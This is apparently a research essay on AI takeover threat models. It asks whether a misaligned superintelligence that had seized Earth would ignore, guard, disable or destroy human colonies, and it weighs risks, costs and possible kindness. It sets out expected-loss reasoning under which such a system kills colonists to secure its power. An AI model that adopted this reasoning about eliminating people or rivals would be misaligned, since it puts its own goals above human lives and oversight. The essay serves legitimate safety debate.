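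Ryan Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, also expects some killing of this kind. An AI that had won most of the power, but not all of it, might improve its odds of keeping it by killing most people. He thinks even a slight preference for keeping people alive could save them from the side effects of industry, but it probably wouldn't do much to stop an AI from killing them to secure its power. In the cases where industry doesn't cause extinction, he guesses that the takeover itself kills about a quarter of people, with a 5 percent chance that it kills everyone. These guesses mainly concern people on Earth, where the takeover happens. Colonists would face an AI that had already won there, so the danger to them would depend on how much its power was still under threat.

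### How dangerous would a colony look?

Distance makes a colony harder to police than a city on Earth. The system learns what the colonists are doing only when light from the colony reaches it, and anything it sends in reply takes time to arrive. The table is for a system that keeps no machines near the colony and whose probes travel at half the speed of light between stars.

| Colony | Delay before it sees a rival being built | Travel time of its response | Total head start for the rival |
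|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | up to 22 minutes | 6 to 9 months with present spacecraft | under a year |
| Proxima Centauri | 4.2 years | 8.5 years | about 13 years |
| 20 light years away | 20 years | 40 years | 60 years |
| 100 light years away | 100 years | 200 years | 300 years |

One commenter on Soares's essay expects AI to go from roughly human level to superintelligence in less than six months, and to reach advanced technology such as nanotechnology in closer to one year than ten. If that guess is about right, a system could ignore Mars and still respond in time to trouble there, or nearly so. But a probe sent to a star 20 light years away might arrive to find a rival that had been building up its industry for decades.

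A small population doesn't guarantee a weak rival either. Another commenter on the essay reconstructs an argument based on the brain's power use. The mathematician John von Neumann's brain used about 20 watts, so a million minds of his ability could in principle run on 20 megawatts, if machines could be made that efficient. A colony of a million people on an airless world would need far more power than that to make its air and food.

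The colonists would also have an unusually good reason to build a rival AI. The economist Naudé (2023) argues in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* that humanity may need its own superintelligence to protect it from one built by aliens. Survivors who had watched a superintelligence take Earth could easily reason the same way, and that superintelligence could predict that they would.

But the same colonists would know better than anyone what building a superintelligence can lead to, and they would have few engineers to spare. Making advanced computer chips now takes thousands of companies in many countries, and a colony would have to replace all of them before its old computers wore out. It would also have very little power. A swarm that turned a third of the Sun's light into usable power would have about six billion billion times the 20 megawatts available to that society of a million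 people. If intelligence has a ceiling, a rival AI might catch up in intelligence, but it would still have to catch up in matter and energy while its opponent kept growing.

### Four ways to deal with a colony

The system could *ignore* the colony, *guard* it, *disable* it by wrecking its computers and chip factories and then leaving, or *destroy* it. We can compare these by their expected loss:

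loss = *p* × *L* + *c* + *v*

Here *p* is the chance that the colony produces a rival that wins, *L* is what the system would then lose, *c* is what the action would use up, and *v* is the value the system places on what the colonists would lose by it. *L*, *c* and *v* are shares of the system's total resources. The numbers in the table are invented. They are based on a case where a successful rival takes everything, so *L* is 1, and where disabling the colony kills a tenth of its people. They leave out the use the system could make of the colony's planet.

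| Option | Chance of a successful rival | Cost of the action | Loss if the system is indifferent | Loss if the colony's survival is worth 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Guard | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Disable | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁷ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Destroy | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁷ | 1.01 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.001 × 10⁻¹² |

An indifferent system does best by destroying the colony, as Soares expects, but only narrowly, since guarding it would lose the system another 9 × 10⁻¹⁷ of its resources. If the system values the colony at more than that, guarding is the better choice. A system that values the colony at a trillionth of its resources, about 11,000 times the threshold, does about 900 times better by guarding.

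Destroying the colony doesn't completely rule out a rival, because a few people might have left before the attack or hidden from it. Disabling the colony works poorly because the colonists can rebuild. The system could return every few years to wreck the new machines, but that would be a kind of guarding. Disabling also suits Earth better than Mars, because people on Earth could live by farming without computers, while colonists might need computers to keep their air breathable.

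The values of *c* in the table are much too high. If the system can reach four billion galaxies like ours, 10⁻¹⁶ of its resources is the output of 40,000 stars. With realistic values, *c* hardly matters, and the choice between guarding the colony and destroying it depends on whether guarding is as reliable as killing. Suppose guards left a chance of 10⁻¹¹ that a rival would win. A system that valued the colony at a trillionth of what it would lose to a rival would then expect to lose ten times as much by guarding as by destroying, and it would kill the colonists even though it cared about them.

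Paul Christiano, in the comment on Soares's essay that also discusses competing AIs, thinks a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being seriously inconvenienced by humanity. He concludes that even tiny preferences about people, for or against, would matter more than the resources and risk involved. He may well be right, since he says "much less" and an inconvenience is a long way from total defeat, but his bounds are too loose to establish it. If the inconvenience meant losing everything, a risk just under a billionth would still outweigh a preference worth a trillionth of the civilisation's resources. His conclusion holds only if the risk from a guarded colony is smaller than the preference, and nobody has estimated that risk.

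The comparison also assumes that the system weighs such small numbers at all. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts, Levin doubts this. He says that when present AIs defy people, they are usually lapsing into a hallucinatory, psychotic or deliberately malicious persona, and he expects some takeovers to happen this way. Such a system might kill everyone even if doing so badly damaged its own interests, and a small preference for sparing people would not protect them. Present systems are weak evidence about a superintelligence, which might have removed such lapses from itself, but he is right that the calculation applies only to a fairly sane one.

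### Could guards hold for as long as the colony lasts?

A commenter on Soares's essay disputes the claim that monitoring is hard, arguing that several superintelligent guards for each human would use little energy compared with the human's own food, let alone compared with a trillionth of all resources. The guards could also run the colonists' homes and control the local machinery. A human body uses about 100 watts, so guards that used as much energy as the bodies of a million colonists would need 100 megawatts, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ of the Sun's output.

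A colony should be easier to guard than Earth. People on Earth can hide a workshop in a forest or a city basement, but people on Mars would live in sealed buildings and run every computer on a power supply that the guards could control. A colonist who worked out how to build a superintelligence would still need a computer to run it on, so the guards wouldn't need to know what the colonists were thinking.

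A harder problem is that guarding the colony would have to work for as long as the colony lasted. A clever population could keep looking for a mistake, and the guards would have to succeed every time. If the colony lasted a billion years, keeping the total risk to 10⁻¹⁵ would allow an average risk of only 10⁻²⁴ a year. If the system destroyed the colony instead, it would still have to keep watching for possible survivors, but it would not have to outwit a million people.

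A small risk repeated for ever doesn't have to add up to a large one, though. If the first system's lead grew so that the yearly chance of a successful rival halved every ten years, the total over all time would be only about 15 times the first year's chance, and almost all the danger would come in the first few decades. If the lead stopped growing, because the system had used everything within reach and discovered all possible technology, the yearly chance would level off, and a colony that lasted long enough could eventually produce a rival. But that rival would begin inside a guarded building and would have to defeat a civilisation of many galaxies. The guards are much more likely to make a mistake than the system is to be defeated, and *p* includes only the chance of defeat.

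The guards might be a danger. Twenty light years from home they would have to act on their own, and a superintelligent guard whose goals drifted would be a far more capable rival than the colonists. The commenter replies that the guards would just be more copies of the reliable machines the system already uses everywhere else. That should satisfy a system that has already sent such machines to other stars. A system that stays near home because it fears drift might prefer to destroy the colony, since it would have to trust the attacking machine for only one trip.

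Levin sees few stable situations in which billions die and the rest cause so little inconvenience that the AI lets them live. He argues that people would resist desperately if industry were boiling the oceans, and that the AI would exterminate them to end the threat unless they defeated it first. This argument fits people on Earth, who would be fighting for their homes. Colonists who arrive in a habitat the AI already controls, or who surrender before any fighting, might never resist enough to become an inconvenience. Levin allows for a remnant in "zoo-like conditions", but his 29 percent estimate covers both that outcome and extinction.

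### Does distance favour the attacker or the defender?

Anders Sandberg, who helped work out a plan for reaching other galaxies, thinks distance "actually makes you safer". In an interview with Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he imagines firing a missile at somebody on Mars, who would have months to move away before it arrived. He expects defence to have the advantage once people are spread out far enough, but not in orbit around Earth, where everything is close together and moving fast. He concludes that war is unlikely at some scales but not at others.

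In a separate episode, Wiblin presents an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge of a war between two civilisations that each control a whole galaxy. An attack at the speed of light gives no warning, but the attacker has to aim it using old information. Between the Milky Way and Andromeda, that information would be five million years out of date when the attack landed. A slower weapon can correct its course on the way, but it gives the defender warning. At 90 percent of the speed of light, that warning could be as long as 250,000 years, and pushing an object off course takes far less energy than launching it. Wiblin concludes that a prepared defender would survive and that the attacker would use more resources than it could gain.

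Human colonists would get almost none of this protection, because in the analysis both sides have the same technology and resources, and the defender has scattered its people over billions of moving habitats. Wiblin himself says that people are most vulnerable while they live on a few predictable bodies such as Earth and Mars. Even Sandberg's months of warning would help only colonists who could move their homes, which people on Mars could not do.

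Defence does work well for the first system, which would be large and dispersed. If attackers nearly always lose, a rival from a colony would have little hope of defeating it, so *p* is smaller and the colonists are less of a threat. According to the forum post *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, a defender must control enough resources to beat any weapon that somebody could make from the resources it doesn't control. The post's example is a friendly AI that stays on Earth while a hostile one escapes and gathers material in space. A commenter replied that large structures in space are fragile, so the side on Earth would have the advantage at first. The post's author tended to agree, but thought the argument still held for an AI that was further out.

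A misaligned superintelligence that controlled one star system would meet the rule against a colony with a few factories, but might not against a colony that could quietly use a whole star system of its own. The guards would therefore have to watch for machines mining nearby asteroids as well as watch the settlement.

Strong defence also gives the system a new reason to worry about rivals. Wiblin expects whoever settles a galaxy first to keep it, so a rival could take resources from the first system just by arriving first. Suppose both sides send probes at the same speed, and the first system launches all of its probes at once. If the rival waits longer than a probe takes to travel between the two, it will reach nothing first, because the first system's probes could already have passed the colony. For a colony 20 light years away and probes at half the speed of light, the rival would have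 to launch within 40 years of the first system. A rival that launched after 20 years would be first to about a quarter of the distant galaxies, those on its own side of the sky.

An attack probe sent at the same moment and speed would also take 40 years to reach the colony, so it would arrive just as the rival's chance ran out. Only something faster could stop the race. Over intergalactic distances, though, a small difference in speed matters more than a head start, which makes the deadline less firm. On a trip of a million years, a probe one part in a thousand faster arrives a thousand years sooner. A late rival with better probes could still reach distant galaxies first, unless the first system's probes were already as fast as possible.

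Travel time also weakens the case for attacking distant colonies, because an attack can't prevent anything that happens before it arrives. Suppose again that the yearly chance of a rival winning halves every ten years, and that the total starts at one in a million. A sixteenth of the danger is left to prevent after the 40-year trip to a colony 20 light years away, but only about a millionth after the 200-year trip to one 100 light years away. Using the table's figure of 10⁻¹⁷ for the resources needed to destroy a colony, an attack stops being worthwhile at about 180 light years, and each tenfold reduction in that figure adds only about 17 light years. The result depends heavily on the ten-year figure, which is invented. If the first system's lead grew more slowly, colonies much further away would be worth attacking.

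### Would silence or simple technology help?

Refusing all contact might keep settlers from being tricked, as Rendall argued, but it does nothing to reassure a system that fears a rival. The system can't tell a harmless silent colony from one that is building an AI, and a colony that goes out of its way to hide may look more suspicious than one that communicates openly.

A colony also seems unlikely to stay hidden. A system that had taken over Earth would have the launch records, the ships' designs, the passenger lists and any messages the settlers sent home. Wiblin thinks that within a thousand years people could place backups of civilisation on random orbits around the solar system. This would help against an attacker in another galaxy, who would have to aim at old positions, but much less against a system with telescopes in the same solar system, because habitats give off heat.

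Giving up advanced technology would reduce the danger for a while. People who had lost the ability to make chips would need generations to recover it, while the first system kept growing. On the ten-year assumption, a delay of two centuries would make a successful rival about a million times less likely. However, they would probably have to live somewhere with breathable air, and they might not stay low-tech. Humans went from the first farms to the first computers in about ten thousand years, and settlers with a few surviving textbooks might do it much faster.

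### The dark forest

Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* contains a famous argument for striking first. He compares the universe to a forest full of hunters, each of whom shoots anyone he finds because he can't know who might shoot him. Some people use this idea to explain why we see no aliens, since any survivors would be hiding. Naudé thinks any advanced civilisation we met would probably be a superintelligent AI built by aliens, and he applies the argument to such AIs.

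The argument has two premises. The first, the *suspicion chain*, is that no civilisation can be certain of another's intentions, partly because the distances make communication hard. The second, the *technology explosion*, is that a weak civilisation could suddenly overtake its neighbours. Together they imply that even a friendly, primitive neighbour could be deadly by the time anyone heard that it had changed.

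Naudé sets this out as a game. Earth either stays silent or broadcasts a signal, and aliens who pick up the signal can reply, stay silent or strike. If they strike, Earth loses 1 and they gain a positive amount for eliminating a possible enemy. Every other outcome is worth 0 to both. The aliens therefore strike, and Earth does best by staying silent. In a second version, Earth can strike the aliens if they hold back, which gives the aliens another reason to strike first.

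The result follows from the game's payoffs, because a strike uses no resources, always works and destroys nothing the attacker values. Naudé notes that a real attacker would be careful, because striking could reveal its position. If we add the resources a strike uses, the chance that it fails and some value for the people it kills, the aliens face the same choice as in the table of four options, except that the game doesn't include guarding.

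The hunters in Liu Cixin's dark forest can't keep watch on each other because they have never met. But a superintelligence from Earth would know where human colonists came from, how many there were and what they took with them, and it could use all of human history to predict their behavior. It could also send machines to live among them and report what they were building, instead of guessing from light years away. It would have much less to fear from a technology explosion in the colony, because the colonists might only discover things it already knew.

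In Naudé's second game, holding back lets the other side strike first, but a young colony couldn't do much harm to a system that controlled the Sun. The system could wait, gather information and still attack later. Waiting is riskier if the colony is decades away by the fastest probe and nobody is there to watch it, so the dark forest argument still partly applies in that case.

Naudé also warns that the whole argument may come from humans projecting their own habits onto machines. He cites work suggesting that superintelligent systems might not see one another as threats, and might prefer to cooperate or keep their distance. If so, the first system might fear a rival less than Soares expects. It would still have reason to prefer that the colonists not build one, because people who had just lost Earth probably wouldn't design a neutral machine.

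## How much would it lose by leaving a small colony alone?

Even a system that didn't fear a rival AI could lose something by leaving a colony alone. The colony would use light and rock, might delay the system's expansion, and would take some effort to build around. A delay could be a far larger loss than the other two combined, but a colony is much less likely than Earth to cause one.

### Light, power and rock

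A planet of radius *R* at distance *d* from the Sun catches a share *R*²/(4*d*²) of the Sun's light. For Earth this is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, the figure Yudkowsky uses in his MIRI essay on sunlight. He likens it to $77 out of the $170 billion that the businessman Bernard Arnault owns. Mars is about half as wide as Earth and one and a half times as far from the Sun, so its share is 5.5 × 10⁻¹¹, or about $9 on the same scale.

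Colonists would use very little even of that. A million people using 10 kilowatts each, a little more than the average American now uses for all purposes, would need 10 gigawatts. This is 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ of the Sun's output, and about half a millionth of the sunlight that falls on Mars. They might need more, because crops grown under lamps turn only a few percent of the light into food, but ten times as much would still be a tiny share. Yudkowsky accepts that people need little, and estimates that all human bodies together run on 800 gigawatts.

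Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that a civilisation setting out now at the speed of light could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies. Many of these are small, and together they are about a billion times as luminous as the Milky Way.

| What the system gives up | Share of the Sun's output | Share of the Milky Way's | Share of all reachable starlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power for a million settlers | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ | 3 × 10⁻³⁷ |
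| Sunlight falling on Mars | 5.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5 × 10⁻²² | 5 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Sunlight falling on Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻²¹ | 5 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| All the light of a star like the Sun | 1 | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻²⁰ |

The last column assumes probes that travel at almost the speed of light. At a tenth of that speed they would reach only a thousandth as much, so every figure in the column would be a thousand times larger.

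A system that can turn matter into energy could get far more from the rock under a colony than from the sunlight that reaches it. Ord notes that matter spiralling into a black hole gives off 5.7 percent of its mass as light. Mars would yield about 3 × 10³⁹ joules this way, roughly a million times the energy of the sunlight that will fall on it over the next five billion years. But the planet will still be there in a million years, while any sunlight the colonists use is lost to the system for good.

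Ord also describes a case in which the system would lose little by waiting. Erasing a bit of information takes less energy in colder surroundings, and the universe is cooling. A civilisation that wanted to do as much computation as possible might therefore store its energy for more than a trillion years before starting. Ord treats the gain as an upper bound, since nobody knows whether hardware could work at such temperatures. A system with this plan would still want to control Mars, but it would have no early use for its rock.

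### A gap in the swarm

Yudkowsky's figure is for a shell with a hole that always points at Earth. Drescher (2026) notes in *Welfare Biology and AI* that Earth moves, so the line from the Sun to Earth sweeps out a ring each year. If the collectors stay out of this ring, the swarm loses about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of its area, roughly 100,000 times as much as the hole. If they steer aside only when they are about to block Earth's light, the loss falls to 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, but every collector needs sensors and thrusters.

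Both calculations treat the Sun as a point, so even the ring is too small for a swarm at Mercury's distance. Light reaches Earth from the Sun's whole disc, which is 109 times as wide as Earth. At Mercury's distance, the beam that reaches Earth is about 860,000 kilometres across, compared with 4,900 kilometres if the Sun were a point. The table shows what share of such a swarm would have to stay open to keep a planet in full daylight.

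| What stays open | For Earth | For Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Moving gap, Sun treated as a point | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Whole ring, Sun treated as a point | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Moving gap, Sun at its real size | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Whole ring, Sun at its real size | 0.7 percent | 0.9 percent |

Nearly all the light through the wider openings would miss Mars, and the system could catch most of it with a belt of extra collectors beyond Mars's orbit. Collectors on ordinary orbits couldn't keep a ring empty anyway, because every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of Mars's orbit. If each collector instead turned edge-on to the Sun only when it was about to shade Mars, it would lose about eleven minutes of collecting time a year on average.

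A large swarm needs this kind of steering whether or not it spares anyone. According to *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023), collectors must make increasingly complex manoeuvres to avoid shading one another as their number grows. If they orbited at random, a swarm whose total collector area equalled that of a complete sphere would catch only about 63 percent of the light, losing far more than it would from a moving gap.

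Heat is a harder problem, at least for Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would shed two thirds of the sunlight as infrared. If it did this evenly in all directions, a planet behind an open gap would receive its normal sunlight plus about an extra two thirds in heat. That would warm Earth by tens of degrees and kill much of the life the gap was meant to save. Mars would warm by a similar amount, but it averages about −60 °C and its colonists would live in sealed buildings, so they might even welcome the warming. To keep Earth livable, the system would also have to direct its waste heat elsewhere.

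In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) finds that a complete sphere of solar panels could leave life on Earth only if it were wider than Earth's orbit and people had some way to cool the planet. Thompson puts the warming from such large spheres at 140 degrees in *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, a news report on this work. Peters also describes a partial sphere, about twice as far from the Sun as Earth is, that would collect 4 percent of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3 degrees. Peters chose that size partly based on how much silicon the solar system contains, so the other 96 percent should not be counted as power lost by sparing Earth.

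Leaving a planet its sunlight would also take constant upkeep, though this would use almost no resources each year. Drescher notes that collectors fail and drift, so a swarm designed to spare a planet would gradually begin to block its light unless something kept it in order. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt observes that human organisations hardly ever do a good job on tiny priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their main work. He thinks AIs in the middle of a huge industrial expansion might be better at it. If a colony ran on its own reactors, the system would not need to maintain a gap in the swarm and would only have to keep its machines off the planet.

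### What a month is worth

In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano guesses that an AI could gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing people. He thinks most of the difference would come from lost time, since keeping Earth livable would delay the AI by "more like a month than a year". Greenblatt expects a delay of less than a month. He thinks it would very likely be under a year and lose the AIs well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Neither models the AIs' expansion, but Ord's work makes it possible to check whether the estimated delays are consistent with the estimated shares of resources.

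Ord calculates that the accelerating expansion of space carries about three galaxies out of reach every year, or one part in 5 billion of those still reachable. A month's delay loses about one part in 60 billion (1.7 × 10⁻¹¹), or a quarter of a galaxy. The proportion is nearly the same for probes at any speed between 2 and 100 percent of the speed of light. Christiano's range of a trillionth to a billionth corresponds to delays of about two days to five years, so his month falls within it.

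A superintelligence that left colonists the whole output of their star would lose as much starlight as it would by setting out less than two thousandths of a second late. A month's delay would lose as much as giving up 1.7 billion stars like the Sun.

The crudest way to leave a gap for Mars is an empty ring in the swarm, which would cut the swarm's power by 0.9 percent. That would lengthen Armstrong and Sandberg's six-hour launch by about three minutes and lose about 10⁻¹⁵ of what is reachable. With their heaviest probes, however, the launches take between 750 and 11,400 years, so the ring would add between 7 and 100 years and lose more than a billionth of what is reachable. The system would then have good reason to steer its collectors so that the gap follows Mars, which would reduce the delay to between 5 days and 3 months.

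Ord's figure depends on the standard model of cosmology, and he mentions some evidence against it. If the expansion of space stopped accelerating, galaxies would not become unreachable in this way, and the main loss from waiting would be uncollected starlight. That loss is about the same size, because a star like the Sun has about five billion years left, and a month is one part in 60 billion of that. Ord expects even this to matter little if the system can get energy directly from matter, because stars turn less than a thousandth of their mass into light.

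A patient system might not be in a hurry. Ord points out that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made the probes faster by one part in 5 billion, or raised the chance of success by as much. A system that spent a few years testing its probes for this reason could protect people in the meantime without any further delay. An impatient system would be much less willing to wait, and a system with competitors can lose a lot from even a short delay.

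### Why Earth costs more to spare than a colony

Christiano thinks people are much more likely to die from the damage rapid industrial growth does to Earth's climate than from a Dyson swarm. Drescher calculates that if industry on Earth gave off heat equal to one percent of the power Earth receives from the Sun, it would warm the planet by about 0.7 degrees. That much power is nearly a hundred times what people use now. If industry doubled every two weeks, as in Hanson's fast case, it would reach that level in about three months. A system that wanted people to survive outdoors would soon have to do most of its building away from Earth.

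This need not delay the superintelligence for long. The factories on Earth could stay at a safe size and send everything they made into space. If building in space were as easy as on Earth, total industry would keep doubling at the same rate, so the delay comes from whatever makes the first factories in space slower to build. At Hanson's pace, industry would double twice in Christiano's month.

A system that starts on Earth also has reason to use Earth's resources. In the essay Christiano was answering, Soares recalls, without having checked, that burning the living matter on a square metre of land yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on it. Applying that figure to the whole planet gives about 260 years of humanity's present energy use, which is an overestimate because oceans and deserts hold much less living matter. The Sun gives off that much energy in less than a thousandth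 of a second. So the forests are worth burning only before the system has a swarm, and Christiano calls the gain a rounding error compared with the delay.

Little of this applies to Mars. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm uses material from Mercury, so people on Mars would not delay the first launches. Waste heat from factories on Earth or Mercury wouldn't harm them either. Greenblatt thinks the system would give up more resources by preserving Earth's environment than by keeping people alive in shelters while it ruined that environment. Running scanned copies of their brains on computers would take even less, perhaps a trillionth of the system's resources. Colonists would already have built their own shelter, so his estimates suggest that sparing them would take less than preserving Earth's environment.

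The difference is larger still for a colony at another star. All the probes for other galaxies leave from the solar system, so a delay there delays them all. A delay at the colony's star holds up only the probes the AI would have launched from that star, and there are none if its probes fly straight to their targets. Even if they hopped from star to star, as Hanson's colonists do, they could use a neighbouring star instead.

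An AI might also value Earth for its own sake. Christiano suggests that it might want to turn Earth into a giant data centre. It would then have to give up that goal to spare Earth, while a distant colony would not interfere with it. An AI could instead care only about Mars, where a colony would interfere, but AIs that people train on Earth seem less likely to end up with such a goal.

### Colonies that would cost more

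Mercury would be the worst place for a colony, since Armstrong and Sandberg's plan uses up the whole planet. If avoiding the colony delayed the system by one five-year round of construction, it would lose about a billionth of everything it could reach, the top of Christiano's range. It would lose much less by moving the colonists. Drescher puts the energy needed to lift material off Mercury at about 10 million joules per kilogram. Lifting ten tonnes for each of a million people would take about as much energy as humanity now uses in an hour and a half, though the ships would need more to reach Mars. The colonists would survive, but moving them would not count as leaving them alone. A colony on the Moon would pose a similar problem if the system wanted to build there first.

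Small settlements scattered around the Sun would be surprisingly hard to accommodate if they lived on sunlight. The Sun's size determines how wide a gap each one needs in a swarm of solar collectors, so a village at Mars's distance needs as wide a gap as Mars does. If the swarm were at Mercury's distance, that gap would take up 2 × 10⁻⁵ of it. A thousand such villages would take up about 2 percent, unless the system caught the stray light further out. It would lose less by closing the gaps and sending the villages power, as long as it was willing to keep supplying them.

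The loss would depend most on the colony's growth. If a million colonists kept using 10 kilowatts each while their number grew by one percent a year, they would need the Sun's entire output after about 3,800 years, or after about 1,900 years at two percent. The colony would run out of room and materials before then, but its demands could outgrow one planet in a few thousand years.

The system would lose little by letting the colonies grow a good deal, provided their growth stopped somewhere. A million colonies with a whole star each would use about 10⁻¹⁴ of the starlight within reach. Leaving people the entire Milky Way would give up about a billionth, the same loss as a five-year delay. But if colonists could go anywhere, they could send out their own probes and claim other galaxies first. The loss would then depend on how many galaxies they reached, unless the system enforced a border,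 which would be a form of guarding.

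## Is a negligible cost enough reason for it to spare people?

A misaligned superintelligence would give up almost nothing by leaving a colony alone, even if the colonists had a whole star to themselves. Many people find this reassuring, but Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that having plenty is not enough reason to share it. Bernard Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he has $170 billion, although $77 is as small a part of his fortune as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output.

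The Arnault analogy is meant to show only that a low cost by itself gives a system no reason to spare anyone. Arnault could buy a $77 cookie if he wanted one, but so could someone with far less money, so whether he wants it matters much more than how rich he is. If he handed out $77 at random until he had nothing left, he would make about 2.2 billion gifts. There are far more than 2.2 billion ways to spend $77, so any particular stranger would almost certainly get nothing. The analogy doesn't rule out other reasons for a system to spare people. Arnault presumably spends far more than $77 on things he likes that bring him no profit.

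It also leaves open whether people would be like a random stranger to the system. Humans would have built the system and trained it largely on their own writing, and it might never have met any other intelligent beings. If it cared about anything besides its main goal, it would be fairly likely to care about people.

### When tiny preferences decide

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano argues that killing people would gain an AI so little that a preference worth between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources, either for or against their survival, would decide whether it spares them. He thinks the real dispute is whether it would have such a preference.

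A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100. Christiano points out that people would spend much more than that on helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. On the same scale, the share of the Sun's output that reaches Earth would be equivalent to about $45,000 a year, and a star for a distant colony, as a share of all the starlight within reach, would be equivalent to a ten-thousandth of a cent.

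In a comment on another of Soares's essays, Christiano explains why he expects an AI to show some kindness. By kindness he means only a willingness to use some resources to give weak, already existing beings what they want. He thinks humans collectively use more than a millionth of their resources this way. If so, anyone confident that an AI would use less than a trillionth expects it to be a million times less kind than the only intelligent species we know.

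He also thinks that a mind with many messy, loosely related preferences has many chances to end up with a kind one. If a system has a hundred motives, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being kind, at least one is kind 63 percent of the time. Yudkowsky argues similarly for an open-ended appetite, expecting that at least one of a hundred motives will always have a use for more energy. It is hard to accept one argument and reject the other without a separate reason to think kindness is rare.

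According to Christiano, Yudkowsky doubts that an AI would be kind because he traces human kindness to about ten accidents of our history. For example, our ancestors needed to trade favours, lived mostly among allies, weren't clever enough to keep exact track of kinship, and used empathy to predict one another. Christiano takes him to mean that aliens might have a 5 percent chance of being kind, and AIs almost none.

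How often minds turn out kind depends on how the accidents combine. If kindness needed all ten, and each independently had an even chance of happening, it would arise in about one mind in a thousand. If any one of them could produce a little kindness alone, about 999 minds in a thousand would have some. Christiano takes the second view and sees no argument that humans were unusually lucky.

Another objection is that we ask about kindness only because humans happen to have it, and that we might as well expect AIs to like art. Christiano replies that every species that builds an AI will wonder whether it will be kind, so humans didn't choose the question to suit themselves. A third objection, which he takes more seriously, is that developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter, whereas evolution shaped humans while they were still fairly dumb. Enough training could remove any kindness that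 lowered the AI's score. He accepts this for cases where kindness is a handicap, but notes that developers also train AIs to imitate people and to seem kind.

Overall, he could accept an estimate as low as 50 percent for the chance that the AI would care slightly about people, but not one as low as 10 percent. He admits that he is arguing from a single species, and one example is weak evidence about a mind that developers would make in a very different way. But it is still evidence against putting the chance near zero.

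### Care for something that isn't us

In the original essay, Soares says that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem, because the care has to last. A young system might like people, then stop liking them as it grows more capable and reconsiders what it wants. One commenter on the essay adds that what a weak system values about people may be compatible with keeping them alive and well, but a superintelligence would find something else that satisfies the same value better.

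Christiano answers that evolution made no effort to make humans kind, so we could fail at alignment and still get some kindness by accident. Soares partly agrees. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he expects it to build an improved substitute, which he doesn't count as survival. Similarly, people who set out to preserve the environment might change it greatly to end the suffering of wild animals or to suit their own taste.

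In his reply to Christiano's longer comment, Soares says "pseudokindness" instead of kindness because he thinks the ordinary word suggests too much. If a system used a trillionth of its resources to grant people their wishes, perhaps only the most careful people would wish in ways that left them alive and well. The system would also have to work out what a baby wants, including whether it wants to grow up. Soares doubts that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He guesses that if we met a young alien species, we would teach it the meaning of friendship instead of giving it what it asked for.

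Christiano told Soares that if most people tried to help another species and found that it hated the help, they would ask what it wanted, learn that it didn't want to be murdered, and not murder it. Soares then became slightly more inclined to expect a misaligned AI to keep people alive and warp them. He thought the argument justified at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of this outcome.

Colonists would need less from the system than Soares's examples assume. A self-sufficient colony doesn't need the system to grant its wishes or work out what its people really want, only to stay away. One participant in the exchange made this point about aliens, saying that if you are worried about harming them with your help, you can leave them alone. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* expects that AIs with messy values drawn from human culture may well respect the boundaries of other beings.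 This motive would lead them to leave existing humans alone, though not to create new ones.

The essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* similarly argues that if AIs care at least slightly about people's welfare, humanity probably survives and lives well, but with only a tiny share of the universe. People wouldn't let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it took almost no resources and carried no risk, and training on human writing might give AIs the same attitude.

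A reader of the essay raised Yudkowsky's billionaire analogy against it, then offered a counterexample. Jeff Bezos had the Apollo 11 rocket's engines recovered from the ocean floor and gave them to the Smithsonian. Rich people do give things away, but the recipients don't choose the gifts, and a superintelligence's gift to humans might be storage space for a brain scan. The essay's author allows that a stingy system could even let everyone die and rebuild humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. A system could therefore care about humanity's future and still kill every colonist.

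### A slight preference may not buy a slight share

Christiano's argument seems to assume that a system which cares a trillionth as much about people as about everything else would give them a trillionth of its resources. A commenter on Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 notes about AI takeover denies that this follows. If he valued peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents, he would spend all his money on peaches, not 1 percent of it on apples. Similarly, a system that would rather have one more galaxy than a living Earth will take the galaxy, however many it already has. It would spare Earth only if it valued each extra galaxy less than the last, or if it liked variety.

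Another commenter estimated that the matter one person needs for a minimally comfortable life could, if turned into an ideal computer, do as much computation in a second as all of today's computers could in three billion years.

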